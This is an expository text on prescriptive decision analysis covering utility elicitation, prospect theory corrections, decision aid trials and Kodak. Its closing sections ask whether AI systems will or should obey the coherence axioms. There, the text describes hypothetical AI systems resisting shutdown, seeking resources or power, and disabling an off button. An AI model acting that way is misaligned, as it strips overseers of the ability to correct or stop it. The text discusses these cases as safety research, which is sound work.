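A client can accept all the axioms and still gain nothing from hiring an analyst. A good decision can turn out badly, so a single result is poor evidence of whether the analyst helped. Results from many decisions are better evidence. If decision analysis works, people who use it should do better on average than similar people who don't.

Bell and colleagues admitted in 1988 that they could cite no trial comparing people who had learned decision analysis with people who had not. They joked about an ideal trial in which 42 of the 50 people taught the method "became rich and beloved", compared with 7 in the control group. Some laboratory results were favourable, but Bell and colleagues did not expect them to convince sceptics. A real trial would need far more than 100 people, because the effect would surely be smaller. If analysis raised the share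 of decisions that turn out well from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Bell and colleagues therefore defended the method on other grounds. They argued that it is easy to follow when the probabilities are known and only money is at stake, that it appeals to many people who have thought hard about choice, and that critics have to propose something better. They conceded that other methods appeal to thoughtful people too.

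The calculation can be no better than the numbers that go into it, so the client's answers need checking first.

### Twelve years of life, valued twice

Besides asking for certainty equivalents, analysts can find utilities by the probability equivalence method, which health researchers call the standard gamble. The analyst fixes the sure outcome, and the client names the chance of success that would make the gamble as good as that outcome.

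Suppose an analyst wants to measure how a patient values years of life in good health. He gives immediate death a utility of 0 and 40 more years a utility of 1. He asks how many years for certain would be as good to her as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. She says 12, so 12 years has a utility of 0.5. A week later he asks how likely 40 years would have to be, with immediate death otherwise, for her to give up a certain 12 years. She says 70 per cent, so the same 12 years now has a utility of 0.7.

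An analyst's advice can depend on which question they use to measure a patient's utilities. Suppose a patient must choose between 12 more years of life for certain and an operation with a 60 per cent chance of 40 years and a 40 per cent chance of immediate death. On a scale where immediate death is 0 and 40 years is 1, the operation has an expected utility of 0.6. The analyst would recommend the operation if her answer to one question put the utility of 12 years at 0.5, but would recommend the certain 12 years if her answer to another put it at 0.7.

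This patient is invented, but the pattern is common. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier findings that the probability method gives systematically higher utilities. In one study it mentions, the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method.

A person's answers under the probability method can also be inconsistent with each other. Oliver (2003) describes a way to check this in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*. Suppose 40 years has a utility of 1, and someone's answers give 20 years a utility of 0.90 and 10 years a utility of 0.75. She should then be indifferent between a sure 20 years and a treatment with a 60 per cent chance of 40 years and a 40 per cent chance of 10, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. In practice, people often demand a better chance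 of the longer life than their earlier answers imply.

### Prospect theory as a correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, pointed out that analysts use expected utility theory both to work out what a client should do and to interpret her answers to questions about her preferences. The first use is prescriptive, but the second assumes that she already chooses as the theory says. Bleichrodt and his co-authors kept expected utility for the advice but used prospect theory to interpret the answers.

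Prospect theory is a descriptive theory that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Under it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. A value function gives the worth of each gain or loss. It flattens as gains and losses grow, and is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. By the 1992 estimate, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

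People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. For gains, the 1992 formula gives a probability p the weight

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

The formula for losses, w⁻, uses 0.69 instead of 0.61. A 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.91. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately and could rank a dominated gamble above a better one. To prevent this, Tversky and Kahneman adopted the method of rank-dependent utility, so w⁺ now has the same role for gains as the function r had in that theory.

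The patient's answers look different in this light. When the analyst asks her to give up a sure 12 years, those years become her reference point. The gamble could gain her 28 years or lose her 12. Let u be the utility of 12 years. If she needs a 70 per cent chance of success, the possible gain and the possible loss balance at that point:

w⁺(0.7) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.3) × u.

The two weights are 0.534 and 0.328, so

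u = 0.534 / (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) ≈ 0.42.

The question about the even chance has a different reference point. The data from 2001 suggested that people answering such questions start from the worst outcome, here immediate death. Every outcome is then a gain or no change, so loss aversion plays no part, and

u = w⁺(0.5) ≈ 0.42.

Her two answers now agree. Real answers seldom match this closely, but in the 2001 experiment the correction removed the systematic difference between the two methods.

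### Agreement between methods

Later tests were less favourable. Oliver interviewed 30 people, mostly students, about gambles on length of life and made seven comparisons between utilities that should have been equal. Three pairs differed significantly without any correction, and three did with the full correction. Correcting only for loss aversion left one significant difference, while correcting only for probability weighting, with the same reference point, left five. With so few people, Oliver could easily have missed some real inconsistencies. He also notes that the 1992 parameters came from gambles for money, and the experiment behind them had only 25 subjects.

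Correcting only for loss aversion would also reconcile the patient's answers. Her 70 per cent would give

u = 0.7 / (0.7 + 2.25 × 0.3) ≈ 0.51,

and her answer about the even chance would give 0.5, as before. So one correction makes her answers agree at 0.42 and another makes them agree at about 0.5. The agreement cannot show which utility is right.

The 2007 study was larger. Sixty-five economics students valued two states of poor health by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. With two health states and three lengths of life, the five methods gave 60 comparisons in all:

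| How the researchers calculated utilities | Significant differences out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, each year of life worth the same | 44 |
| Expected utility, later years worth less | 45 |
| Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters | 33 |
| Prospect theory with parameters fitted to these students | 15 |

Prospect theory clearly described the students better, although the fitted version had more parameters. Correcting with the 1992 parameters went too far, because the certainty method then tended to give higher utilities than the probability method. The students also varied a great deal. Median estimates of loss aversion were near 2, with interquartile ranges typically about 1.5, so a correction based on average parameters will be badly wrong for many clients.

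The experiment also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have people compare one gamble with another instead of with a sure thing. Two of the five methods did this. For example, students compared a 35 per cent chance of living 24 years in moderately poor health with some chance of living 24 years in full health, where the alternative in both gambles was death. The median student needed a 17 per cent chance of full health to consider the gambles equally good, which implies a utility of 0.17/0.35 ≈ 0.49 for the poorer health. The median answer to the ordinary probability question was 0.68. The two methods without a sure thing agreed with each other if each year of life was assumed to have the same value, but not if later years were assumed to be worth less.

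An analyst who asks such questions may not need to estimate anyone's loss aversion. But Allais would object that these questions leave out the value that certainty has in itself.

Clients may not see the gambles as gains and losses. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that the vast majority of its subjects saw through a loss frame and subtracted the stated loss from the money they began with. If a client reasons this way, an adjustment for loss aversion corrects for a bias that did not affect her answer. Giving up years of life may feel more like a real loss than handing back an experimenter's money, so the result may not apply to patients.

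Public spending can depend on the choice of method. Health economists count benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year in a health state with a utility of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a healthy year. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, imagine a treatment that costs 20,000 euros a year for 30 years and restores people with moderate difficulty walking and some other slight problems to full health. The standard gamble gives their condition a utility of 0.706, so the treatment gains 30 × 0.294 = 8.82 quality-adjusted years, at about 68,000 euros each. After correction, the utility falls to about 0.46 and the cost of each quality-adjusted year to about 37,000 euros. A health service that paid up to 50,000 euros per quality-adjusted year would reject the treatment on the first figure and fund it on the second.

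Another common method, which asks how many years of life people would give up to be healthy, gave nearly the same utility after correction. But Lipman and colleagues warn that corrected utilities tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, which could alone explain the agreement. In the extreme case, a formula that turned every answer into 0.5 would make all methods agree perfectly. When they wrote, no country had adopted the correction in its guidelines for economic evaluation.

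### Correcting a client who disagrees

Suppose the operation offers our patient only a 45 per cent chance of 40 years. An analyst who applied the full correction would give the sure 12 years a utility of 0.42 and recommend the operation. Yet by both her answers, she should refuse it. She has said that even a 50 per cent chance is worth no more than 12 years, and on another day she wanted a 70 per cent chance.

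To justify that, he would have to believe that she has a utility for 12 years that both answers misrepresent. Bell and colleagues called this kind of hidden utility a Platonic myth.

Benjamin and colleagues cite a defence by Daniel Hausman, who argues that economists can attribute a stable preference to someone without supposing that it literally exists. The attributed preference is an account of what matters most to her, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of Platonism, but she can affirm or dispute the account only if somebody shows it to her. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow for this in their 2001 proposal, since they recommend their formula only where an analyst cannot correct for biases in conversation with the client. The formula therefore suits a survey of thousands of people, but an analyst who is meeting with a patient should show her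 both answers and let her decide what to revise.

Conversation may also give a different result from the correction, which usually lowers the utility of a sure middling outcome and so makes people seem less cautious. Benjamin and colleagues let students reconsider their investment choices. They estimated that the variance of random errors fell by 70 per cent, but found no systematic change in the students' caution. This does not support the idea that people become less cautious when they correct their own mistakes. However, the estimates of caution were imprecise, and choosing a pension is quite different from deciding whether to risk death.

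Lipman and colleagues also question whether loss aversion is a bias, since losses may simply hurt more than equal gains please. They would remove it when measuring the value of health, then let policy makers add a premium for preventing losses if they think one is justified. An advantage of this approach is that it makes the judgement public. But an analyst who removes an individual client's loss aversion and her way of weighting probabilities takes Savage's side against Allais before the client has had a chance to choose between them.

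### Trials of decision aids

Medicine has controlled evidence of the kind Bell and colleagues lacked. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or website, sets out the choice, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review in the Cochrane database of medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

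| Measure | Result with a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Choice fits the person's informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Undecided about own values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
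| Regret | 1.2 points lower, possibly by chance | 22 |

These effects are large. If 40 per cent of patients made choices that fitted their informed values under usual care, about 70 per cent would do so with an aid. This measure comes closest to what Bell and colleagues meant by a better decision. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result, but high confidence in the results for knowledge and accurate views of risk.

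Most of the trials did not report clearly whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid. Such knowledge can sway answers about feelings more easily than answers about facts. A patient who has just worked through a booklet on her values may say that they are clear to her because she thinks they should be, but thinking so is less likely to make her answer a question about survival rates correctly.

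The trials are precise enough to make a large reduction in regret unlikely, but regret is a poor measure of a decision because it depends partly on luck. A well-informed patient also knows more about what she turned down, which may give her more to regret. Ms Jones, for example, might have had more to regret if she had read the second label on her ball.

Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when patients used an aid with the clinician, and no longer on average when they used it beforehand. Baron's warning that a calculation can take more effort than it is worth is therefore a minor concern in the clinic, although patients also spend time on the aids at home.

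However, a decision aid does not have to include an expected utility calculation. The trials are good evidence that people choose better when someone sets out the options, explains the risks and asks what they care about. They cannot show whether multiplying utilities by probabilities would help further.

### Teaching people to choose

Baron counts teaching as another kind of prescription. For instance, a course might teach a better rule of thumb to replace one that leads to a bias. Researchers can test a course more easily than they can test advice on a single large decision, because they can assign people to it at random and give everyone the same problems afterwards.

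But a higher score on problems like those in the lessons would not show that people choose better elsewhere. Among the Chinese supermarket customers, consistency in an experiment poorly predicted consistency in the shop. A convincing trial of training would test people weeks later, on decisions unlike those in the lessons, without reminding them of what they learned.

### Kodak's billion dollars

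Businesses seldom run trials on their own decisions, but some keep records. *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) uses Kodak's records to estimate that decision analysis contributed about a billion dollars to the company over the decade. Clemen and Kwit say organisations often find such gains hard to document because each project is different. They also credit the method with encouraging careful thought about strategy and a better understanding of risk.

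There was no control group for the billion-dollar figure, so someone has to judge what the managers would have done without the analysis to estimate what it contributed. Managers and analysts who have spent months on a project are not impartial judges of that.

The small firm with the new product shows a further problem. Suppose that it is risk-neutral and was about to license its design for $200,000 when an analysis persuaded it to launch, which has an expected value of $240,000. An analyst who goes by expected values would record a gain of $40,000. But that figure relies on the sales manager's probability of success, 0.4. If she was overconfident and the probability was really 0.3, the launch was worth

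0.3 × 900,000 − 0.7 × 200,000 = $130,000,

and the analysis cost the firm $70,000 on average. The record would still show a gain, because it uses the same mistaken number as the advice. Comparing forecasts with results over many projects would expose a consistent error of this kind, so a company that wants to know the value of its analyses should keep both.

By 2012 Kodak was bankrupt and selling its patents. Matheson (2012), in *Kodak joins the pantheon of “Brain Dead” companies*, lists it with General Motors, Westinghouse and other large companies that declined. Kodak might have failed sooner without its analysts, so the bankruptcy doesn't refute the estimate, but it does show that a company can record large gains on particular projects and still fail as a whole. An analysis can only compare the options it is given, and the decisions that ruin a company may be ones that nobody thought to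 analyse.

### Preparation and arithmetic

A decision analysis helps a client in several ways at once. The analyst may suggest an option she had missed, find facts she lacked or make her think about what she wants. The medical trials suggest that decision analysis is worth doing.

Calculation can reveal things that conversation would probably miss, such as the conflict between the doctor's probabilities or how much a trial in one city is worth to the small firm. But the doctor's calculation involved no utilities, and the firm's could be done in money alone if the firm was risk-neutral. So even if a trial of decision analysis showed that calculation helped, it would not necessarily show that eliciting utilities helped.

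To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign clients to different amounts of help. One group would decide as they normally do. A second would work with an analyst on their options, aims and probabilities, answer the questions about utility, and then choose for themselves. A third would do the same but also see the expected utility of each option before choosing. Every group that works with an analyst should answer the utility questions, because answering them may clarify what clients want even if nobody uses the numbers. A fourth group could see the expected monetary value of each option instead of its expected utility.

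Such a trial would have to be very large if the calculation seldom changed anyone's mind. The studies of take-the-best found that simple rules often lead to the same choice as a fuller method. Suppose that the calculation favours a different option from the client's own choice for one client in five, and that seeing it raises those clients' chance of a good result from 50 to 60 per cent. If the other clients' chance stays at 50 per cent, the average across all clients rises by only 2 percentage points. Researchers would need about 9,800 people in each of the two groups to detect that difference.

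The researchers could do better by asking every client for a provisional choice after the preparation, before anyone sees the calculation. They would then show the calculation to a random half of the clients whose choice it contradicted, since there is little to test when it supports the choice. They would need only about 385 people in each group, which would mean preparing about 3,850 clients instead of 19,600. Withholding the calculation from some clients would be fair as long as nobody knew whether it helped.

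The measure of success would have to fit the decision. For a company's bids or insurance policies, researchers could agree in advance to measure profit, adjusted for risk. Mr Johnson's choice between two jobs has no such measure. The researchers could ask him a year later how his life compares with what he said he wanted, but his wishes may have changed with the job.

The same approach could test the prospect theory correction without relying on agreement between methods. When corrected and uncorrected utilities led to different advice, an analyst could give the client both recommendations and the reasoning behind each, without saying which used the correction. If clients usually chose the advice based on corrected utilities and still preferred it some weeks later, that would be better evidence for the correction than two methods both producing 0.42.

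## Which role coherence norms could play for AI systems

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how the coherence axioms apply to AI systems. Some expect capable systems to satisfy the axioms whether or not anyone designs them to, and others treat the axioms as an ideal for designers to aim at. Critics think the axioms are a poor standard for AI, and that systems would be safer if they broke some of them. Since the 1980s, a few engineers have used the axioms more modestly, as an aid to deciding with limited time and information.

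### The prediction that AI will be coherent

The prediction goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would come to act as if it maximised expected utility. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste its energy driving in circles. Competitors have a reason to find such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can rewrite its own software could look for all its weaknesses, and would have a reason to remove each one unless the repair required too many resources.

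Omohundro thought the result could be dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play afterward. It would also try to get more resources, because they make almost any goal easier to achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the argument to losses that involve no exploiter. In one example, Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more people and $900,000 by doing the reverse. To avoid all such waste, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuse every option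 that costs more, although he need not have a figure in mind.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but adds that a very intelligent machine may still look coherent to us because we would not notice its remaining mistakes. A chess beginner watching a grandmaster may miss mistakes in the same way, but she knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. If people did not know a machine's goals, they could hardly tell its mistakes from unusual preferences.

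Training might also push AI towards coherence. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward, but warns that a trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own goal. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends the idea that systems face pressure to pursue goals. This pressure need not affect every system, because AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that a system might have no preferences that its choices could frustrate.

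### Sure losses and real agents

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits the argument into three claims: an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can be money-pumped, advanced AI will not fall for money pumps, and knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first claim fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Suppose an AI refuses to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. Bales shows that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but it isn't a sure loss, because the payment reduces the AI's risk.

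The money pump for completeness has a different weakness, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley identified in 2023. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this weakness in a broader case against expected utility. Suppose an AI that buys art for a museum cannot rank a painting against a sculpture. It prefers the painting unscratched, but it cannot rank the scratched painting against the sculpture either. It might therefore swap the painting for the sculpture, and then the sculpture for the scratched painting. It can avoid this simply by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule never makes it act against a preference, because it did not prefer the scratched painting to the sculpture.

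This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. But Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. An AI agent that starts each session afresh, or hands half a job to a copy of itself, may not have that information. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

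Even a real weakness may not be worth repairing. Researchers looking for people who had lost money through circular preferences found almost none outside the laboratory, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competitive markets drive out the traders who would exploit such people. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro on the forum LessWrong, points out that the expected utility theorem does not by itself imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

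Coherence can also be too hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2022 result by Camara that, for many utility functions, no practical method of choosing can satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a utility function could maximize it approximately and be somewhat incoherent, or adopt a simpler one and be coherent. For instance, a delivery planner whose goal is the cheapest route through 50 addresses could switch to the goal of always going to the nearest address next. Its choices would be perfectly consistent, but its routes would cost more.

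The third claim is doubtful because any behaviour fits some utility function. If a robot only twitches, an observer can say that it values that exact sequence of twitches above everything else. The Allais gambles raised the same problem, since describing the outcomes finely enough removes any violation. A useful prediction therefore needs some assumption about what the AI cares about.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that the threat of exploitation will turn AI systems into expected utility maximisers, but assumes that they are maximisers in order to study what follows. Tarsney finds that power is useful for most goals. But in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power unless one knows its goals, so this finding predicts little about what the agent will choose. It predicts more if the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly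 absolute power.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, gives a more informative prediction and does not rely on exploitation. Suppose that a program chooses between two treatments. Treatment X cures 80 per cent of patients with a certain gene and 20 per cent of those without it, and treatment Y cures half of everyone. The program knows what share of patients has the gene but cannot test for it. If it chooses well, it will switch from Y to X when that share passes 50 per cent, because

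0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

By varying the share and seeing where the program switches, an observer learns something about the cure rates the program implicitly uses. The theorem generalises this to a wide class of problems, in which an agent that does well under many such changes must act as if it had a roughly accurate model of causes and effects. The reason to expect orderly beliefs here is the agent's competence rather than the need to avoid a sure loss. But the theorem takes the goal of curing patients as given, so it does not show that an AI's preferences will be coherent.

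### An ideal for designers

Predicting that AI will obey the axioms is different from wanting it to. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) divides the theory of artificial agents in a similar way. Descriptive researchers study existing agents and hope to learn how to read a system's goals from the inside of a neural network. Normative researchers try to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle. They start from AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every possible model of the world in full detail. No computer could run AIXI, and it is not part of the world it models, so they look for an ideal that a physical machine could approach.

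The ambitious hope was that people who understood the ideal well enough could build a safe AI by hand. mattmacdermott thinks this hope has faded because ordinary machine learning has advanced so quickly. The more modest hope is that the ideal is easier to understand than real agents, and that understanding it provides most of the insight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and reject another argument for the ideal. The argument is that intelligence requires rationality, and rationality requires maximising expected utility, so any sufficiently intelligent system that acts on human values must turn them into a utility function. Designers would then have to find the right one.

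Even if that were true, coherence would not make the goal a good one. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, so an AI could satisfy all of them while pursuing something terrible. Coherence might make it more dangerous, since a system with conflicting goals would often undermine its own efforts. Designers can also use the ideal to score a system without building it to calculate expected utilities, just as Hullman uses the ideal to score people.

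### Leaving gaps on purpose

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility. Like many decision theorists, they think it is enough that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences coherently. They also give two reasons for building AI with gaps in its preferences. First, if people have not decided how to weigh two values against each other, an AI that has decided for them may push them towards one without their noticing. Second, researchers have shown that maximisers with a wide range of utility functions would seek power and avoid being switched off.

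Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead an AI that is coherent only within each task. Giving it a different reward for each task would not be enough. If an assistant earns 10 points for a translation and 4 for fixing a program, and wants the largest total over the day, it has a reason to talk its user into asking for translations. Their AI would compare two days only if they contain the same tasks at the same times. It would still want to do each task well, but it would have no preference between a day of translating and a day of fixing programs.

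Thornley proposed an AI that people can switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the difficulty that Thornley proved. A robot that prefers its off button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a robot with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. A robot with enough preferences to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

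Making the robot indifferent would not solve this. Suppose it is indifferent between making five chairs before someone switches it off and making nine chairs without interruption. If it could make a tenth chair by disabling the button, it would prefer to do so. If instead it does not rank the two options, a tenth chair need not make it prefer disabling the button, just as a penny need not settle the choice between an apple and an orange. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps in preferences into large systems.

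Benavoli and colleagues reach incomplete preferences by another route. They build on an earlier model in which a robot can act, do nothing or let a human decide. Suppose it can book a flight that is worth 10 to its owner if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and it thinks she wants it with probability p. Booking at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Asking first is worth 10p if she always answers correctly, which is never worse. But if she gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, asking is worth

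7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3,

which is better than booking only if p is less than 0.7. A robot that is too sure of her wishes will therefore stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind: if the human makes mistakes, the robot stays under her control only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants.

Incomplete preferences matter here because they can look like mistakes. AI companies commonly train language models by having people choose the better of two answers, often without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone choosing between a kind answer and a blunt, accurate one may choose differently on different days. An AI system designed on the assumption that she has a complete ranking will treat her as often mistaken, which gives it less reason to consult her.

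Benavoli and colleagues would also give up continuity in the off-button case. The robot would give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over its task, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disobeying. Such a robot resembles the AI in Bales's example. It would choose a plan that achieves nothing over one that completes the task with a one-in-a-million chance of accidental disobedience, if the first plan made that chance even very slightly smaller. To avoid this, designers would have to tell the robot to ignore very small risks, and decide how small a risk must be to ignore.

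The title's claim that safety "requires" these changes is too strong, because the proofs hold only under the assumptions of particular models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fully coherent AI might be safe if it remained uncertain about its utility function. These critics also keep much of the theory they criticise. The robot that decides whether to ask its owner is comparing expected utilities, and an agent can give up completeness or continuity without having circular preferences.

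Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace coherence as the main standard with norms suited to an AI's social role. In their view, a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in that standard should help decide what it is. This addresses which preferences are acceptable, a question the axioms leave out. But a role can still require some of the axioms. A program that advises doctors would do its job badly if it put a patient's chance of having a disease at 70 per cent and the chance of not having it at 50 per cent.

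They also observed in 2024 that most AI systems were tools, which do a limited amount of computing and then stop. This has become less true. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI agents could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. An agent that works this independently has more opportunity to act on preferences that extend beyond its current task.

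### Programs that advise people

The engineers who first put decision analysis into computers wrote programs that gave advice and left the choices to people. *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Holtzman and Breese, 1985) describes RACHEL, an experimental program that helped infertile couples choose a medical treatment. RACHEL first collected the couple's preferences, then built an influence diagram for their case and calculated a recommendation. The couple could then change the model to see what difference it made.

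The program began with preferences because they determine which facts matter. Someone buying a car may care a lot about fuel and not at all about whether the bolts are metric, so a model of her decision should leave out the bolts. Holtzman and Breese also required such programs to state the rule that turns the model into advice, so that the decision maker could approve it. Here the rule was to maximise expected utility.

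Heckerman's program Pathfinder helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. In the 1970s, most designers of medical programs had given up on probability theory, partly because experts would have had to supply too many numbers, and used improvised scores instead. Heckerman objected that programs that imitate experts also copy their mistakes. He called Pathfinder a "normative expert system" because it followed the rules of decision theory. In Bell and colleagues' terms, its purpose was prescriptive because it was meant to help pathologists.

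Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 100 findings. An early version assumed that, for any given disease, the findings were independent. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a finding is four times as common in the first as in the second. If a patient has the finding, the probability of the first disease is 0.8. A second finding that occurs exactly when the first does adds no information, but a program that treated the two as independent would multiply the odds to 16 to 1 and report a probability of about 0.94.

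Heckerman developed diagrams that let an expert compare diseases two at a time, and he and the expert built the structure of a better model in about 40 hours. Another technique cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Heckerman found that the gain in accuracy was well worth the extra work. Both versions of Pathfinder gave coherent probabilities, so the gain came from better knowledge of the diseases. The comparison did not test whether pathologists did better with Pathfinder than without it.

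Language models can now build decision models from an ordinary description of the problem. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model lists the options, picks out the features that matter, weights them, and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. This sum is much like the one in multi-attribute utility theory. The language model also writes an explanation of the choice.

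In one test, models had to choose the most profitable fruit to grow, using reports from the US Department of Agriculture. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 77 per cent of the time with DecisionFlow and 57 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The 120 problems covered every possible set of two or more fruits from the same seven. Random guessing would be right about 30 per cent of the time. If the fruits' ranking was the same throughout, someone who knew only the most profitable fruit, and guessed when it wasn't an option, would be right about 69 per cent of the time. The improvement may therefore reflect better judgement about one or two fruits rather than better decisions in general.

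The fruit test also specified a goal, which was profit. When the goal is less clear, DecisionFlow has the language model infer a utility function from the description and its instructions. A patient's description of her illness may not reveal how she would weigh a longer life against a painful operation. A program that advised her would have to ask, as RACHEL did, and let her reject the weights it had inferred.

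### An AI that consults the axioms for itself

An AI might also use coherence norms to help make its own choices. Eric Horvitz, who worked on Pathfinder with Heckerman, took a step toward this in the late 1980s by using decision theory to control how long a program should reason before acting. Suppose a program is recommending emergency treatment. The first second of calculation improves the recommendation by 20 points, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2.5, while each second of delay harms the patient by 3 points. The program should stop after three seconds. Like Baron, Horvitz counted the burden of thinking as part of the problem, but here that burden falls on the patient rather than on the machine doing the thinking.

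Levine describes another kind of bounded reasoner, one that considers only beliefs of some simple form and adopts the one closest to the result of Bayes's rule. If q is a possible belief and p is the exact result, the distance between them is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log[q(z)/p(z)],

where the sum runs over the possible states z. The distance is infinite if q gives any chance to a state that p rules out.

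Suppose a machine has broken down because either its pump or its valve is faulty, but not both, and the two are equally likely. A reasoner that can only treat the two parts as independent cannot represent these probabilities. The distance between its probabilities and the correct ones is infinite if it gives any probability to an impossible case, such as both parts being faulty. To keep the distance finite, it has to become certain that one particular part is faulty and the other is sound. Its probabilities are then coherent, but an engineer who trusted them would have an even chance of replacing the wrong part.

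In both examples, whether the method helps depends on what it does for the patient or the engineer. Prescriptive advice always needs a client like them, whose interests and considered judgement determine what counts as better. Bell and colleagues, Gilboa, and Holtzman and Breese all had human decision makers in mind. Applying their tests to an AI that consults the axioms for itself is an inference from the human case, and it works only if someone can fill the client's role.

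The AI itself is one candidate for the client. A language model can read Savage's argument for the independence axiom and Allais's argument against it, and report which it accepts. But its designers can train it to accept either one. If they reward it for obeying independence, its later endorsement is weak evidence that the axiom suits it. Education shapes people's judgements too, but teachers have far less control over what their students think. It is also unclear whether AI systems have interests. A sure loss isn't bad for a system that has none, but any that do have interests could be clients in much the same sense as people.

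The person or company that uses the AI is a more obvious candidate. Suppose that a firm's AI purchasing agent makes 10,000 trades a day, and one trading partner in 1,000 notices its circular preferences and takes 60 dollars. The firm loses about 600 dollars a day, so it has a good reason to make the agent's preferences transitive. But it might not want them to be complete. If its managers have not decided how much extra they would pay a supplier that treats its workers better, they may want the agent to ask them before it signs a contract instead of filling the gap itself.

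If the firm is the client, the agent's coherence matters in the same way as Pathfinder's, because the agent works for somebody else. The AI is then not really receiving advice. Several people may also have a claim to be the client. A company that sells an assistant may want people to use it as much as possible, while a user may want to finish early and her neighbours may want her to stop using it to write complaints about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this conflict in their proposal to negotiate standards. Coherence does not resolve it, since an assistant could be perfectly consistent in serving any one of these parties.

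### Advice for an agent that can be rebuilt

Mr Johnson's analyst could do little to change how Mr Johnson thought, but the designers of an AI that had the same trouble comparing options could retrain it. One suggestion is therefore to split "prescriptive" into two senses, the best way to build a reasoner with limited resources and the best way to help an existing reasoner make up for its faults.

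Advising people and designing systems can call for different methods. An adviser may give a busy person a rule of thumb because that person has no time to calculate how much thought a choice deserves. Designers can calculate that in advance, with far more time and computing power than the finished system will have, and build in the answer. In the emergency example, they could work out that three seconds of deliberation is usually best and program the system to stop deliberating at that point. That is closer to engineering than to advice, although Baron describes prescription in general as a kind of engineering.

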